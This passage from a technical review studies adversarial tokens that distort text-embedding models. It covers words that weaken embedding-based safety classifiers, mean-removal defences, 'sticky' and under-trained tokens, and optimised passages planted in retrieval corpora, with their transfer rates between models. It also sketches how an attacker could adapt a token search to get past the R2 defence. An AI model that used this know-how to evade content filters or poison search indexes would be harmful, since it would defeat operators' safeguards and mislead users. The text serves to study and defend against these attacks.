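Their conjecture about rarely trained tokens is meant to explain this. Training gathers the vectors of frequent tokens into one region, which must be away from the ideal position because common words would otherwise distort every sentence that contained them. Rare tokens stay near their random starting points, a few of which happen to be near the ideal position.

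The Romanian words among T5's strongest tokens fit this well, but the strongest positive tokens on two of the other models fit it badly. On nomic-embed-text-v1, that token is the marker that opens every text. On Jina's model, it is the marker that closes every text, and it raised average similarity from 0.62 to 0.73. No tokens are more frequent than these markers, and training updates them at every step.

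Another possible explanation is that a marker contributes the same thing to every text's vector, and the mean embedding consists of what all texts have in common, so adding more copies of the marker would add more of the mean. Something similar may happen on T5, because the winner of a 2024 Kaggle competition had already found one of its two best positive words by trying tokens whose vectors lie near that of T5's end-of-text marker. Both explanations could hold if a rarely trained token happens to start out close to the marker.

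Based on their conjecture, Liang and colleagues recommend that developers leave markup and foreign words out of the vocabulary, or reset the vectors of rare tokens to the average token vector and then fine-tune the model. Resetting would also test the conjecture, since the strongest words should lose their effect if it is correct, but the paper reports no such experiment.

### Each model has its own mean

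The mean direction explains why one word can shift every text within a model, but not why the same word should work on another model. The output dimensions of different models have no common meaning, so each model's mean direction exists only in its own embedding space. A large mean in both models shows only that each has a direction in which a word could push texts. To transfer this way, a word has to move texts toward T5's mean in T5's embedding space and toward the target model's mean in the target's space.

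The lists of the strongest words do not suggest that this is common. Liang and colleagues give the two best positive and two best negative words for each of five models, and no word appears for more than one model. Three of the models use BERT-style tokenizers, so differences in vocabulary are not the whole reason. But the top two out of tens of thousands of tokens is a strict test, because a word that ranks first on one model could rank fiftieth on another and still do serious damage there.

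Ren and colleagues describe the mean as a direction that is both intrinsic to each model and transferable, but they don't compare how far the same words move texts toward the mean in different models. It would be easy to measure this for several thousand ordinary words in two models. If the effects correlated strongly, the mean direction would also explain transfer, although it would still be unclear why the words have similar effects in both models.

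### Subtracting the mean or projecting it out

Ren and colleagues compare two ways of removing the mean. The first, which they call R1, is the remedy Liang and colleagues had proposed. It subtracts the mean embedding and rescales the result to length 1:

R1: (e − μ) / ‖e − μ‖

The second, R2, removes whatever component the vector has along the mean direction μ̂, and then rescales:

R2: (e − (e·μ̂)μ̂) / ‖e − (e·μ̂)μ̂‖

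The T5 example shows the difference. Each vector in the table below has three components. The first is along the mean, the second is perpendicular to it and carries the text's own content, and the third is along a direction in which the word pushes all texts alike. The third row is an invented case in which the word pulls texts both toward the mean and in the third direction.

| Text | Untreated | After R1 | After R2 |
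|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | (0.84, 0.54, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Word pulls toward the mean only | (0.94, 0.34, 0) | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Word also pushes sideways | (0.94, 0.24, 0.24) | (0.28, 0.68, 0.68) | (0, 0.71, 0.71) |

If the word only pulls texts toward the mean, R2 undoes its effect completely and R1 undoes most of it. With R1, subtracting 0.84 from 0.94 leaves 0.10 along the mean, which grows to 0.28 when the short remaining vector is rescaled to length 1.

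For a logistic regression, the subtraction in R1 has no effect by itself, because it changes every text's score by the same amount and the constant learned in training offsets the change. Any benefit comes from the rescaling, which restores the shrunken differences between texts. R2 also removes the coordinate along which a large weight could go unnoticed.

Neither remedy removes the sideways push. After R2, the embedding of the text in the third row is 45 degrees from where it would be without the word, and half of its squared length comes from the word. The push was already as large as the text's own content before R2 (0.24 each), and rescaling enlarges both equally.

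Either remedy eliminates positive words as Liang and colleagues define them. Once the mean is close to zero, every text's average similarity to the collection is about zero, and appending words to the text doesn't change that. But a word that isn't positive in this sense can still mislead a classifier.

Ren and colleagues prefer R2 because of the error in estimating the mean. Suppose the estimate is μ + ε, where ε has a component of size α along the mean direction and a part ε⊥ across it. Writing ẽ for e − μ, the correctly centred vector, they show that before rescaling

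R1 leaves ẽ − αμ̂ − ε⊥

R2 leaves approximately ẽ − ε⊥

For example, if the true mean has norm 0.84 and the estimate has norm 0.80 and exactly the right direction, R1 leaves a component of 0.04 along the mean in every text. R2 leaves none because it uses only the direction of the estimate. The derivation assumes that the error is small and that a text's own content is nearly perpendicular to both the mean and the error.

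Sampling error is unlikely to matter much, since with 100,000 sentences the random error along the mean is at most about 0.003. The error can be far larger if the sentences used for the estimate differ from the texts the system embeds. On multilingual-e5-large-instruct, Ren and colleagues found that the mean hardly depends on the language but does depend on the instruction. When they put an instruction to classify the text in front of each sentence, the mean norm rose from 0.85 to 0.93 and the mean direction turned by 30 degrees. If a developer estimated the mean without the instruction and then applied R2 to texts that include it, a shared component of about 0.46 would remain, half of the original. Many embedding models expect such instructions, so a filter needs a mean estimated with the same instruction it uses in operation.

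### Removal against a model's own words

Liang and colleagues tested R1 on one model, sentence-t5-base, using one positive and one negative word, both found on that model. Without R1, the words lowered the AUC of all three kinds of classifier to near chance. They report that the AUC dropped much less with R1. This partial recovery on one model doesn't support their claim that the method can eradicate the risk.

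The negative word is the harder case, because the search chose it for pushing texts away from their own paraphrases, regardless of whether it moved them along the mean. The T5 figures give a rough estimate of how removing the mean affects the best such word. A text and its paraphrase have a similarity of 0.96, of which the mean contributes 0.71. That leaves 0.25 out of a possible 0.29, so their similarity after removal would be about 0.86. The word lowers the original similarity to 0.89. If it leaves the component along the mean unchanged, 0.18 of the 0.29 remains, and the similarity after removal is about 0.62. Most of the damage would then be perpendicular to the mean, where neither R1 nor R2 can remove it.

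They also tried standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. An early version of their paper reported that this gave some protection, but the current version reports that it gives no significant protection and sometimes lowers the AUC further. Standardisation removes the mean just as R1 does, so its failure needs an explanation.

Liang and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary texts vary little along the mean direction, while the words push texts along it. Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the push. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 along the mean and 0.10 along a direction that separates harmful from harmless texts. A push of 0.10 along the mean then becomes 3.3 units, while an equal difference in harmfulness becomes 1 unit. R1 stretches all directions by the same factor, so the two stay in proportion.

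The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Standardisation treats each of T5's 768 coordinates separately, but the mean direction may be spread across many of them. The argument holds as stated only if most of the mean is concentrated in a few coordinates.

### Removal on ordinary texts

There is much broader evidence on whether the remedy makes the classifier worse on ordinary texts. Ren and colleagues applied R1 and R2 to 38 embedding models and tested each on more than 600 tasks from the Massive Multilingual Text Embedding Benchmark, a large public collection of tests for embedding models.

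Ren and colleagues measured the change with a paired t value, which is the average change over a group of tasks divided by its standard error. They counted values above 2 as gains and values below −2 as losses. On classification tasks, R2 produced a gain in 29 of the 38 models and a loss in none. Models with a larger mean norm tended to benefit more, with a steady rise in the averages for classification.

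| Mean norm | Models | Average t value on classification |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.30 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 6 | 2.46 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 10 | 3.31 |
| 0.75 and above | 20 | 3.91 |

These values measure how consistent the gains are, not how large. On snowflake-arctic-embed-m, a model that benefits more than most, R2 raised the average score over a shared set of tasks by 0.57 percentage points. Removing a random direction instead raised it by 0.005 points, averaged over four attempts. The improvement is therefore specific to the mean direction, but small. On ToxicChat, a benchmark task built from toxic messages to chatbots, only one of the 38 models had its score change by more than 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, and that score improved.

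The choice of models also favours the method. After noticing that the method helps most on models with a large mean, Ren and colleagues preferred to add models with a mean norm of at least 0.5. They disclose this preference, and only four of the 38 models have a norm clearly below that threshold. The count of 29 is therefore a poor guide to how the method would perform on a randomly chosen embedding model, though an operator can measure a model's mean norm before deciding whether to use it.

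The effect on retrieval is less consistent. Five related Snowflake models account for about 80% of the total effect by one of the measures Ren and colleagues use. On sentence-t5-base, the only model on which anyone has tested removal as a defence, R2 made retrieval worse (t = −3.77), and R1 did slightly more harm. An operator who uses the same vectors for search and filtering can avoid this harm by applying R2 only to the copy that goes to the classifier. The classifier needs retraining on the treated vectors, but the embedding model doesn't.

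Removing more than the mean brought no benefit. Ren and colleagues compared nine treatments on five models. One treatment, an older method called All-but-the-Top, subtracts the mean and then removes the direction in which the remaining vectors vary most. Its results were within 0.18 percentage points of R2's, even though the extra direction was nearly perpendicular to the mean in three of the models.

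Full whitening hurt all five. Whitening finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary independently and rescales them to the same spread. A direction with hardly any variation then has as much influence as one that separates topics, and any noise in it is amplified. Standardisation can also amplify noise, but it only rescales the original coordinates. Ren and colleagues limit their conclusion to untuned, full-strength whitening, since gentler versions had helped with sentence similarity in earlier work.

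### Transferred and adaptive sequences

Apparently nobody has tested removing the mean direction against sequences from another model, or against an attacker who knows about the removal. Liang and colleagues tested the defence with T5 words on the T5 encoder, and Ren and colleagues ran no attacks. The 38 models don't include any of the three large targets in the transfer experiment, so the benefits measured on those models may not carry over to the targets.

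An attacker who knows about R2 can include it in the search. Projection and rescaling are smooth operations, so the gradient still passes through them to the token vectors. A search for words that raise similarity to ordinary texts would fail because the treated mean is close to zero, but the attacker could instead maximise the average similarity between texts that all contain the word. By the identity for the mean norm, this average equals the squared length of those texts' mean, so a large value would give a direction in which the word pushes every text. We don't know how strong such words would be. The attacker can only choose from a limited set of real tokens, and on e5-base-v2 even the untreated mean direction had no strong positive word.

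Testing the transferred words would take much less work and help to explain why they transfer. On GTE-Qwen2-7B, a T5 word lowered the logistic regression's AUC from 0.86 to 0.59. One could estimate that model's mean embedding, apply R2, retrain the classifier and add the same word again. If the AUC returned to near 0.86, the word would appear to act along the model's mean direction. If it stayed near 0.59, the word would appear to act perpendicular to the mean, as one would expect if it transfers because of its meaning.

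## Tokens that distort similarity in forty embedding models

If the same tokens disturb different embedding models, separate searches of those models should turn up many of the same tokens. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the vocabularies of 40 embedding models from 14 families without using gradients. They found 868 "sticky tokens", which pull the similarity of sentence pairs toward a fixed value.

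The study did not test tokens from one model on another, so it is not a transfer experiment. But a token that appears on two models' lists has passed the same test on both, which is equivalent to a successful transfer. A token missing from the second list may have narrowly failed the test and could still distort similarity in that model. The overlap between lists therefore gives a lower limit on transfer. As far as the published examples show, the overlap is substantial among models that start from the same pre-trained network and slight among others.

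### What makes a token sticky

Let u be the average similarity between single tokens, each embedded as if it were a whole text. Chen and colleagues call a token t sticky if, for every pair of sentences s₁ and s₂,

|sim(s₁, s₂ with n copies of t) − u| ≤ ε

The condition must hold whether the eight copies go at the start of the sentence, at the end or in random positions. The tolerance ε varies by model.

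On sentence-t5-base, u is about 0.8 and ε is 0.11, so a sticky token must bring every pair to a similarity between 0.69 and 0.91. Two ordinary texts have an average similarity of 0.71 on this model, so a typical pair meets the condition without the token. The least similar pairs make the condition hard to meet, because a single pair outside the range disqualifies the token.

The mean direction may explain why similarities settle at one value. On this model, a text whose embedding points exactly in that direction has an average similarity of 0.84 to other texts. As Chen and colleagues added more copies of a Romanian word, the median similarity approached 0.8. They tentatively suggest that sticky tokens pull sentences toward a focal point, "potentially the origin". The mean direction is a better candidate, because cosine similarity depends only on direction and the origin has none.

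### The four steps of the detector

Testing every token on every sentence pair would take too long, so the detector narrows down both. It first discards sentence pairs whose similarity is already above u. The pairs come from standard English collections for testing sentence similarity.

The second step removes tokens that typed text can't produce. It removes only three of T5's 32,100 tokens, but 22% of the 30,522 tokens in the uncased BERT vocabulary. Many of the tokens removed from BERT are presumably pieces that occur only inside longer words.

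In the third step, the detector inserts each remaining token into one sentence of five sampled pairs and records how the similarities change. The sticky score for one way of inserting the token is

score = (M⁺ + αF⁺) / (M⁻ + βF⁻ + sim(s₁, t) + γ)

M⁺ is the sum of all increases in similarity and M⁻ the sum of all decreases. F⁺ and F⁻ are the shares of pairs whose similarity rose and fell, respectively. The constants α and β set how much these shares count, and γ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. sim(s₁, t) is the token's similarity to the sentence, and it lowers the score of tokens that raise similarity because of their meaning.

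For example, let α and β be 0.1 and the token's own similarity 0.70. If the five changes are +0.10, +0.08, +0.06, +0.04 and −0.02, the score is (0.28 + 0.08) / (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.70), or 0.49. A token with changes of +0.02, +0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and −0.02 scores 0.09. The detector adds each token's scores over the sampled pairs and the three ways of inserting it, then shortlists the top 2% of tokens.

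The fourth step checks each shortlisted token against the definition, using all the pairs that survived the first step.

The score favors tokens that raise similarity, and the only pairs tested start below u. The detector therefore targets much the same tokens as Liang and colleagues' search for positive words, and the two searches agree where they can be compared. Both found the Romanian word on sentence-t5-base and the marker that opens every text on nomic-embed-text-v1. The detector cannot find negative words, which push a text away from its own paraphrase, so the 868 tokens cover only one of the two kinds of harmful word.

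The term sim(s₁, t) may also cause the search to miss some positive words, because it lowers the score of tokens close to the mean direction, which are similar to most sentences. Liang and colleagues' 13-second method looks for these tokens.

The search took 2.5 hours on sentence-t5-base. Chen and colleagues checked the result against a slower run with ten copies and ten sampled pairs, which they treated as correct. The faster settings were 92.1% accurate, so the lists probably contain some errors.

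### Comparing the counts

The number of sticky tokens ranges from 2 on Salesforce's SFR-Embedding-2_R to 103 on GTE-Qwen2-7B, one of the targets in Liang and colleagues' transfer test. The counts don't follow model size. Among the 11 models built on T5, the rank correlation between size and count is 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

GTE-Qwen2-7B has 103 sticky tokens, or 0.07% of its vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 23 million parameters, has 21, which is the same share of a much smaller vocabulary. Vocabulary size does not explain the counts in general, though, since a smaller Qwen2-based model with the same vocabulary as GTE-Qwen2-7B has only five.

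That model and SFR-Embedding-2_R have the two lowest counts. They are also the only two whose shortlists fall clearly short of the stated 2% of tokens, at 1.6% and 1.4%, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why. The smaller shortlists could account for only part of the difference in counts, since SFR-Embedding-2_R has very few sticky tokens even in proportion to its shortlist.

The tolerance also makes it hard to tell from the counts which models are easier to disturb. Chen and colleagues set it separately for each model, based on the spread of the shortlisted tokens' distances from u. It ranges from 0.03 to 0.21, and the test is more lenient for models on which these distances vary widely. This probably helps explain why 36 of the 40 models have between 7 and 40 sticky tokens.

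### Sticky tokens on a model with a small mean

The 21 sticky tokens on all-MiniLM-L6-v2 seem to contradict the mean-direction account, because Ren and colleagues found that this model's mean vector has a norm of only 0.19. Two ordinary sentences have a similarity of about 0.04 on average, so the model's vectors are spread almost evenly around the origin.

Across the eight models in both studies, the correlation between the mean norm and the number of sticky tokens is only 0.18. The adjustable tolerance might obscure a real relationship, but a model can have sticky tokens without a large mean norm.

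The definition still implies that a sticky token moves texts toward the mean direction. By the same averaging argument as for positive words, a text with a sticky token has a cosine of at least (u − ε)/‖μ‖ with the mean direction. On all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the average similarity u of single tokens is 0.20, the tolerance ε is 0.087, and ‖μ‖ is 0.19, so this cosine is at least about 0.60.

The table compares this minimum with the average cosine of ordinary texts, which equals the mean norm. The models whose names begin with bge or e5 are BERT-style encoders.

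| Model | Ordinary texts, average | Texts with a sticky token, minimum | Sticky tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 21 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 20 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 18 |
| e5-base | 0.84 | 0.79 | 21 |
| sentence-t5-base | 0.84 | 0.82 | 21 |
| e5-small | 0.86 | 0.88 | 17 |

On most of these models, the minimum is close to the value ordinary texts already have, so the definition guarantees little. On all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the minimum is three times the ordinary value. If that model's 21 tokens meet the definition, they move texts a long way toward a mean direction that ordinary texts barely share. A small mean norm would then show only that ordinary texts lie far from the mean direction, not that added tokens can't push them toward it.

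This calculation is weakest in assuming that the tokens meet the definition. The detector checked them only on pairs with a similarity below 0.20, from collections that contain many related sentences, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many such pairs remained. The sentences also differ from the Wikipedia text used to compute the mean norm. Measuring the sentences' cosine with the mean direction before and after inserting the tokens would be more convincing.

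It would also show whether removing the mean is worth trying as a defence on such models. When Ren and colleagues projected out the mean direction of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the average score on ordinary tasks fell by 0.05 percentage points. An operator could therefore apply this defence with almost no loss of performance on ordinary tasks, although it brings no benefit on ordinary texts.

### Which models share sticky tokens

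The most widely shared sticky token is the marker that T5 puts at the end of every text. It appears on 12 lists, including those of all 11 models built on T5. A reserved token from the end of T5's vocabulary appears on eight of those 11 lists.

Chen and colleagues do not report how much the lists overlap. Their paper prints about five examples for each model, chosen partly for similarity across models, so an exact calculation isn't possible. The T5 examples allow a rough estimate because the 11 models belong to three series, Sentence-T5, GTR and Instructor, all built from T5 networks of four sizes. These networks share a tokenizer, but each has its own weights.

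Leaving out the end marker, the printed examples share at least one token in all ten pairs of models that start from T5 networks of equal size. The Romanian word, for instance, appears for the smallest model of each series. Of the 45 pairs that differ in size, only 15 share an example, and it is always the same reserved token. The choice of examples exaggerates sharing overall, but there is no obvious reason for it to favour pairs of equal size. Sharing a tokenizer therefore seems to matter less than sharing the starting weights. Further training turned the same T5 network into three different embedding models without removing its sticky tokens.

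The 18 models with BERT-style vocabularies share far fewer of these tokens, apart from markers. The marker that separates or ends texts is among the examples for eight of them. The examples also include about 30 ordinary English words, but only one of these appears for two models. Even e5-small and e5-base, which belong to the same family and use the same vocabulary, have no ordinary word in common.

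However, so few examples can easily miss an overlap. E5-Mistral has 31 sticky tokens, and its descendant SFR-Embedding-Mistral has 46. The printed examples for the two share no tokens. But even if all 31 were among the 46, five tokens drawn at random from each list would have none in common about 55% of the time.

Lists of single tokens are also a poor guide to transfer between models with different tokenizers. A word that is one token in T5 but three in Qwen2 cannot appear on a Qwen2 model's list, however much it harms that model. The most widely shared tokens are also the least likely to remain single tokens under another tokenizer. For example, BERT and T5 both have an end marker that tends to be sticky, but they write it differently, so neither marker is normally one token in the other model. The lists are therefore compatible with Liang and colleagues' finding that some T5 words weaken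 classifiers on GTE-Qwen2-7B and E5-Mistral, but they don't help predict which words will.

### Under-trained tokens as a possible cause

Chen and colleagues suspect that many sticky tokens come from gaps in training. About 7% of the 868 sticky tokens are special tokens such as markers, which are overrepresented, since they make up well under 1% of most vocabularies. Another figure, the 22% that contain characters outside the English alphabet, is hard to interpret without knowing how common such characters are in the 40 models' vocabularies, some of which are multilingual.

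*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes under-trained tokens in language models, which are in a model's vocabulary but rarely or never occur in its training text. They arise because developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model, from a different and smaller collection of text. A username that is frequent in that collection can get its own token but hardly appear in the model's training text.

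Land and Bartolo find candidates by inspecting the weights. If a model has separate tables for input and output tokens, training directly changes a token's input vector only when the token occurs in the text. The vector of a token that never occurs stays at its small starting value, or shrinks if training includes weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero. Short input vectors therefore indicate under-trained tokens. If the model uses one table for both, they instead look for tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of known unused tokens.

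They then asked the model to repeat each of the top 2% of candidates, and confirmed a token if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. On OLMo, a language model with public training data, the weights closely tracked how often each token had occurred in that data. Testing the top 2% confirmed 175 tokens, compared with 191 when they tested the entire vocabulary.

Models that share a tokenizer can differ considerably in how many under-trained tokens they have, because under-training depends on how well the tokenizer matches each model's training text. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. They attribute the low number in GPT-NeoX partly to the training of its tokenizer and model on the same data.

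Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, directly measured the overlap in glitch tokens between models, counting a token as a glitch token if a chatbot failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. The 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 shared 1,070 glitch tokens, an overlap of 34%, although they use the same tokenizer. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the overlap was 65%. Glitch tokens are a broader category than sticky tokens, but the Llama result resembles the one for T5, where models of different sizes shared few sticky tokens.

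If sticky tokens are under-trained, their vectors would also change little in later training, which would explain why they persist when developers turn one T5 network into several embedding models. But the explanation does not fit the most widely shared tokens. End markers count against it, as they do against Liang and colleagues' conjecture about rare tokens. Chen and colleagues describe T5's reserved tokens as unused, yet T5's pre-training uses them as placeholders for stretches of hidden text. The first placeholder, which must be among the most frequent, is sticky on all three models of the second-largest size. Many of the BERT examples are common English verb forms.

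The sticky tokens may therefore have several causes. Chen and colleagues did not compare the lengths of these tokens' input vectors with those of other tokens. That comparison would show how many of the sticky tokens are under-trained, and would require no new searches.

### Attention on one model

The researchers examined how much attention sticky tokens receive inside sentence-t5-base. They added either a sticky or a randomly chosen token to each of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and recorded how much attention the other positions gave it. In a sentence of 20 tokens, equal attention would give the added token a weight of about 0.05. In the middle layers, the weights of sticky tokens were often above 0.4, while those of randomly chosen tokens followed a smoother, bell-shaped distribution.

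They also measured how far apart the two distributions were in each of the 12 layers. The gap was moderate up to the sixth layer, then grew and was largest near the end.

This suggests how one token can change an averaged embedding by more than its own share. If the other positions attend heavily to it, their outputs all gain a shared component that remains in the average. But the analysis doesn't show that this attention causes the change in similarity. Showing this would require blocking attention to the added token and checking whether the effect disappears.

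The mechanism also can't work the same way in every model. E5-Mistral uses causal attention, so a token at the end of a text can affect the embedding only through later copies of itself and through the final position. T5 words still weakened a classifier on E5-Mistral, so a different mechanism must be responsible there. It may be attention from the final position, but Chen and colleagues analyzed the mechanism only in sentence-t5-base.

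### Sticky tokens against ordinary ones

Chen and colleagues tested 11 models on 16 benchmark tasks with no insertion, with sticky tokens, and with the same number of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, a comparison that the transfer experiment by Liang and colleagues lacks. The insertions amounted to 10% of each text's length. The results for sentence-t5-base depended heavily on the task.

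| Task | No insertion | Ordinary tokens | Sticky tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical retrieval (NFCorpus) | 28.64 | 28.48 | 13.65 |
| Scientific retrieval (SciFact) | 45.76 | 44.58 | 26.76 |
| Newsgroup clustering | 49.27 | 37.17 | 35.38 |
| Recognising users' intent | 69.70 | 66.57 | 66.83 |

In medical retrieval, sticky tokens cut the score by more than half, while ordinary tokens had hardly any effect. In newsgroup clustering, sticky tokens lowered the score by 13.9 points, but ordinary tokens lowered it by 12.1. In intent recognition, ordinary tokens did slightly more harm than sticky ones.

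Chen and colleagues compared sticky tokens with other tokens 30 times, on clustering and retrieval with five models, and conclude that sticky tokens are significantly more destructive. The average difference is 2.23 points (p = 0.017), but the median is about 1 point. Four of the comparisons, all of them retrieval with two models built on T5, account for 80% of the total difference.

Three of the 16 tasks are classification, the use that matters for filters. Averaged over these tasks and the eight encoders in the comparison, ordinary tokens lowered the score by 2.68 points and sticky tokens by 2.65. On these models, then, the tokens that the detector picked out were no worse for classification than random ones. The larger models gave a different result. On E5-Mistral and GTE-Qwen2-7B, ordinary tokens cost 1.7 points on average and sticky tokens 4.5. (A third large model, GritLM-7B, points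 the same way, but its scores without any insertion are so low that something may have been wrong with the set-up.)

Some tokens may still harm classifiers built on encoders, despite the even result there. At 10% of the length, a short message receives only one or two tokens, whereas the detector tested eight copies. It is also unclear whether the classifiers' training texts contained added tokens. If they did, the classifiers could adapt, and the experiment would understate the harm to a filter trained on clean text.

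The harm from ordinary tokens also varies greatly from model to model. In newsgroup clustering, they lower the score of instructor-base by 2.1 points and that of e5-base by 21.6. A transfer test therefore needs to measure its control tokens on the target model. Someone who measured them only on instructor-base would mistake a 20-point drop caused by a sequence on e5-base for strong transfer, although random tokens lower the score as much.

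The control tokens must also be in the same position as the sequence. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* reports that adding irrelevant text at the start of a document reduced its similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than adding it at the end. One draw of random tokens isn't enough, either. On instructor-base, ordinary tokens lowered the score for clustering biology papers from 26.40 to 18.05, while sticky tokens lowered it only to 26.05. Chen and colleagues report one score per case, so their results can't show whether most random tokens would lower the score this much or the draw was unlucky.

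Ordinary tokens making up 10% of a text did little harm to classification on GTE-Qwen2-7B and E5-Mistral, so it is somewhat more likely that the transferred T5 words in Liang and colleagues' experiment had an effect of their own. But these figures can't fill the gap in that experiment, because 16 copies of a word can make up half or more of a short request, and nobody has reported how that many ordinary tokens affect those classifiers.

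## Optimised passages moved from one search model to another

Much of the evidence on the transfer of long optimised sequences between models comes from search engines rather than classifiers. An attacker optimises a passage until its vector lies close to the vectors of many queries, then adds it to the engine's document collection. These passages can reach the top results for nearly every query on the model used to build them, but they almost always fail on another model unless the two models started from the same weights.

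### How a planted passage reaches the top results

An embedding-based search engine returns the stored passages whose vectors score highest against the query's, by dot product or cosine similarity. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong, Huang and colleagues exploited this by adding a few passages whose tokens they had changed to maximise similarity with a set of training queries. The engines also returned these passages for queries outside that set.

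To plant one passage, the attacker maximises the dot product between the passage's embedding and the mean embedding of a sample of queries. To plant several, the attacker clusters the queries and optimises one passage for the mean of each cluster. In both cases, the attacker swaps tokens using the HotFlip method, usually over 50 or 100 positions.

Success is the share of test queries that return at least one planted passage in the top 5, 10 or 20 results, depending on the study. This measure is demanding because, to reach the top 20 in a collection of 2.7 million passages, a planted passage must outscore all but 19 of the genuine ones.

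Zhong and colleagues' passages also worked on queries from other datasets, but the same model still did the ranking, so this did not test whether the passages transfer between models.

### Seven models against one another

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) tested the same attack across seven small encoders, all of which compare texts by dot product. They used Contriever and Contriever-ms, a version with further training on MS MARCO. They also used two versions of DPR, with DPR-nq trained on the Natural Questions dataset and DPR-mul on several datasets. The other three encoders were ANCE, TAS-B and Dragon+.

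Li and colleagues first repeated the original attack with five random seeds and mostly got similar results. On ANCE, for example, ten passages reached the top 20 for 14.3% of queries, compared with 14.7% in the original. The main exception was Contriever-ms, where a single passage succeeded for 48.4% of queries, compared with 0.5% in the original. They suspect the 0.5% is a typing error.

For the transfer test, they optimised passages on each model using training queries from Natural Questions, added the passages to that dataset's collection, and had each of the seven models rank the expanded collection. The table gives success rates in per cent for 50 passages built with the faster version of their attack. Rows are source models and columns are target models.

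| Source | Contriever | Contriever-ms | DPR-nq | DPR-mul | ANCE | TAS-B | Dragon+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Contriever-ms | 8.9 | 95.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DPR-nq | 0.1 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DPR-mul | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ANCE | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TAS-B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
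| Dragon+ | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

Li and colleagues also give three companion tables, for ten passages and for the original code. Across all four tables, 144 of the 168 results between different models are 0.0%. Natural Questions has about 3,450 test queries, so 0.0% means at most one query succeeded. Only transfer from Contriever-ms to Contriever exceeds 0.5%. It reached 0.8% with ten passages and 3.1% with 50 using the original code, and 3.1% and 8.9% respectively using the faster version. A repetition on MS MARCO led to the same conclusion.

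### A weak target or a related pair

Some of these attacks succeed because the target is generally weak rather than because of anything it shares with the source. Passages optimised on any of the source models have some effect on Contriever, but much cruder attacks also work on it. In a separate test on FiQA, a collection of about 58,000 financial texts, Li and colleagues optimised passages without using any queries. Adding about six of these passages, or 0.01% of the collection's size, was enough to reach Contriever's top 20 for more than 80% of queries.

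Even so, Contriever's weakness as a target explains only a small part of the 8.9% success rate of passages from Contriever-ms. Passages from the five models unrelated to Contriever succeed against it for 0.16% of queries on average. Those from Contriever-ms succeed more than 50 times as often, so the relation between the two models must account for most of the effect. The relation helps far less in the other direction, where Contriever's passages succeed against Contriever-ms for only 0.5% of queries.

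When a target model is resistant, a low transfer rate is weak evidence about the pair. Even passages optimised on DPR-nq itself succeed for only 12% of queries, so transferred passages have little room to succeed. Dividing each transfer rate by the success rate of passages optimised on the target itself makes the comparison fairer. By this measure, transfer from Contriever-ms to Contriever keeps 9% of the possible effect, DPR-mul to DPR-nq 3%, and DPR-nq to DPR-mul 1%. Every other combination keeps about 0.5% or less. The three highest values all come from pairs of related models, although the two DPR results are based on only 10 to 14 queries each.

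### A stronger search on nine models

A weak search might explain the poor transfer, since passages that barely succeed on the model they were optimised for have little effect to carry over. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) introduced a stronger search, GASLITE, which keeps a fixed statement at the start of the passage and optimises the 100 tokens after it. In each of 100 rounds, GASLITE averages the gradient over 50 slightly altered versions of the text, which gives a better estimate than a single gradient. It then revises 20 positions in turn, testing 128 candidates for each and discarding any whose tokens would change when written out as text and tokenised again.

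The main tests used MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages. In one, the attacker targets queries on a single topic, such as mortgages or Harry Potter, and sees half of them while optimising the passages. In another, the attacker targets queries of every kind. The table gives the percentage of unseen queries for which a planted passage reached the top ten on the model it was built for. The last column shows the results when the 100 passages are replaced with 100 ideal vectors, placed exactly at the means of the query clusters, whether or not any text could produce them.

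| Model | Similarity | One topic, 1 passage | One topic, 10 passages | All queries, 100 passages | All queries, 100 ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 | 39.0 |
| MPNet (dot) | dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 | 81.1 |
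| E5 | cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 | 47.1 |
| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| MPNet (cosine) | cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Ben-Tov and Sharif then tested each model's passages on all the others. Their passages worked much better on the models they were optimised for than Li and colleagues' did, but transfer was still generally limited. It occurred mainly between models in the same family, and they name three such pairs.

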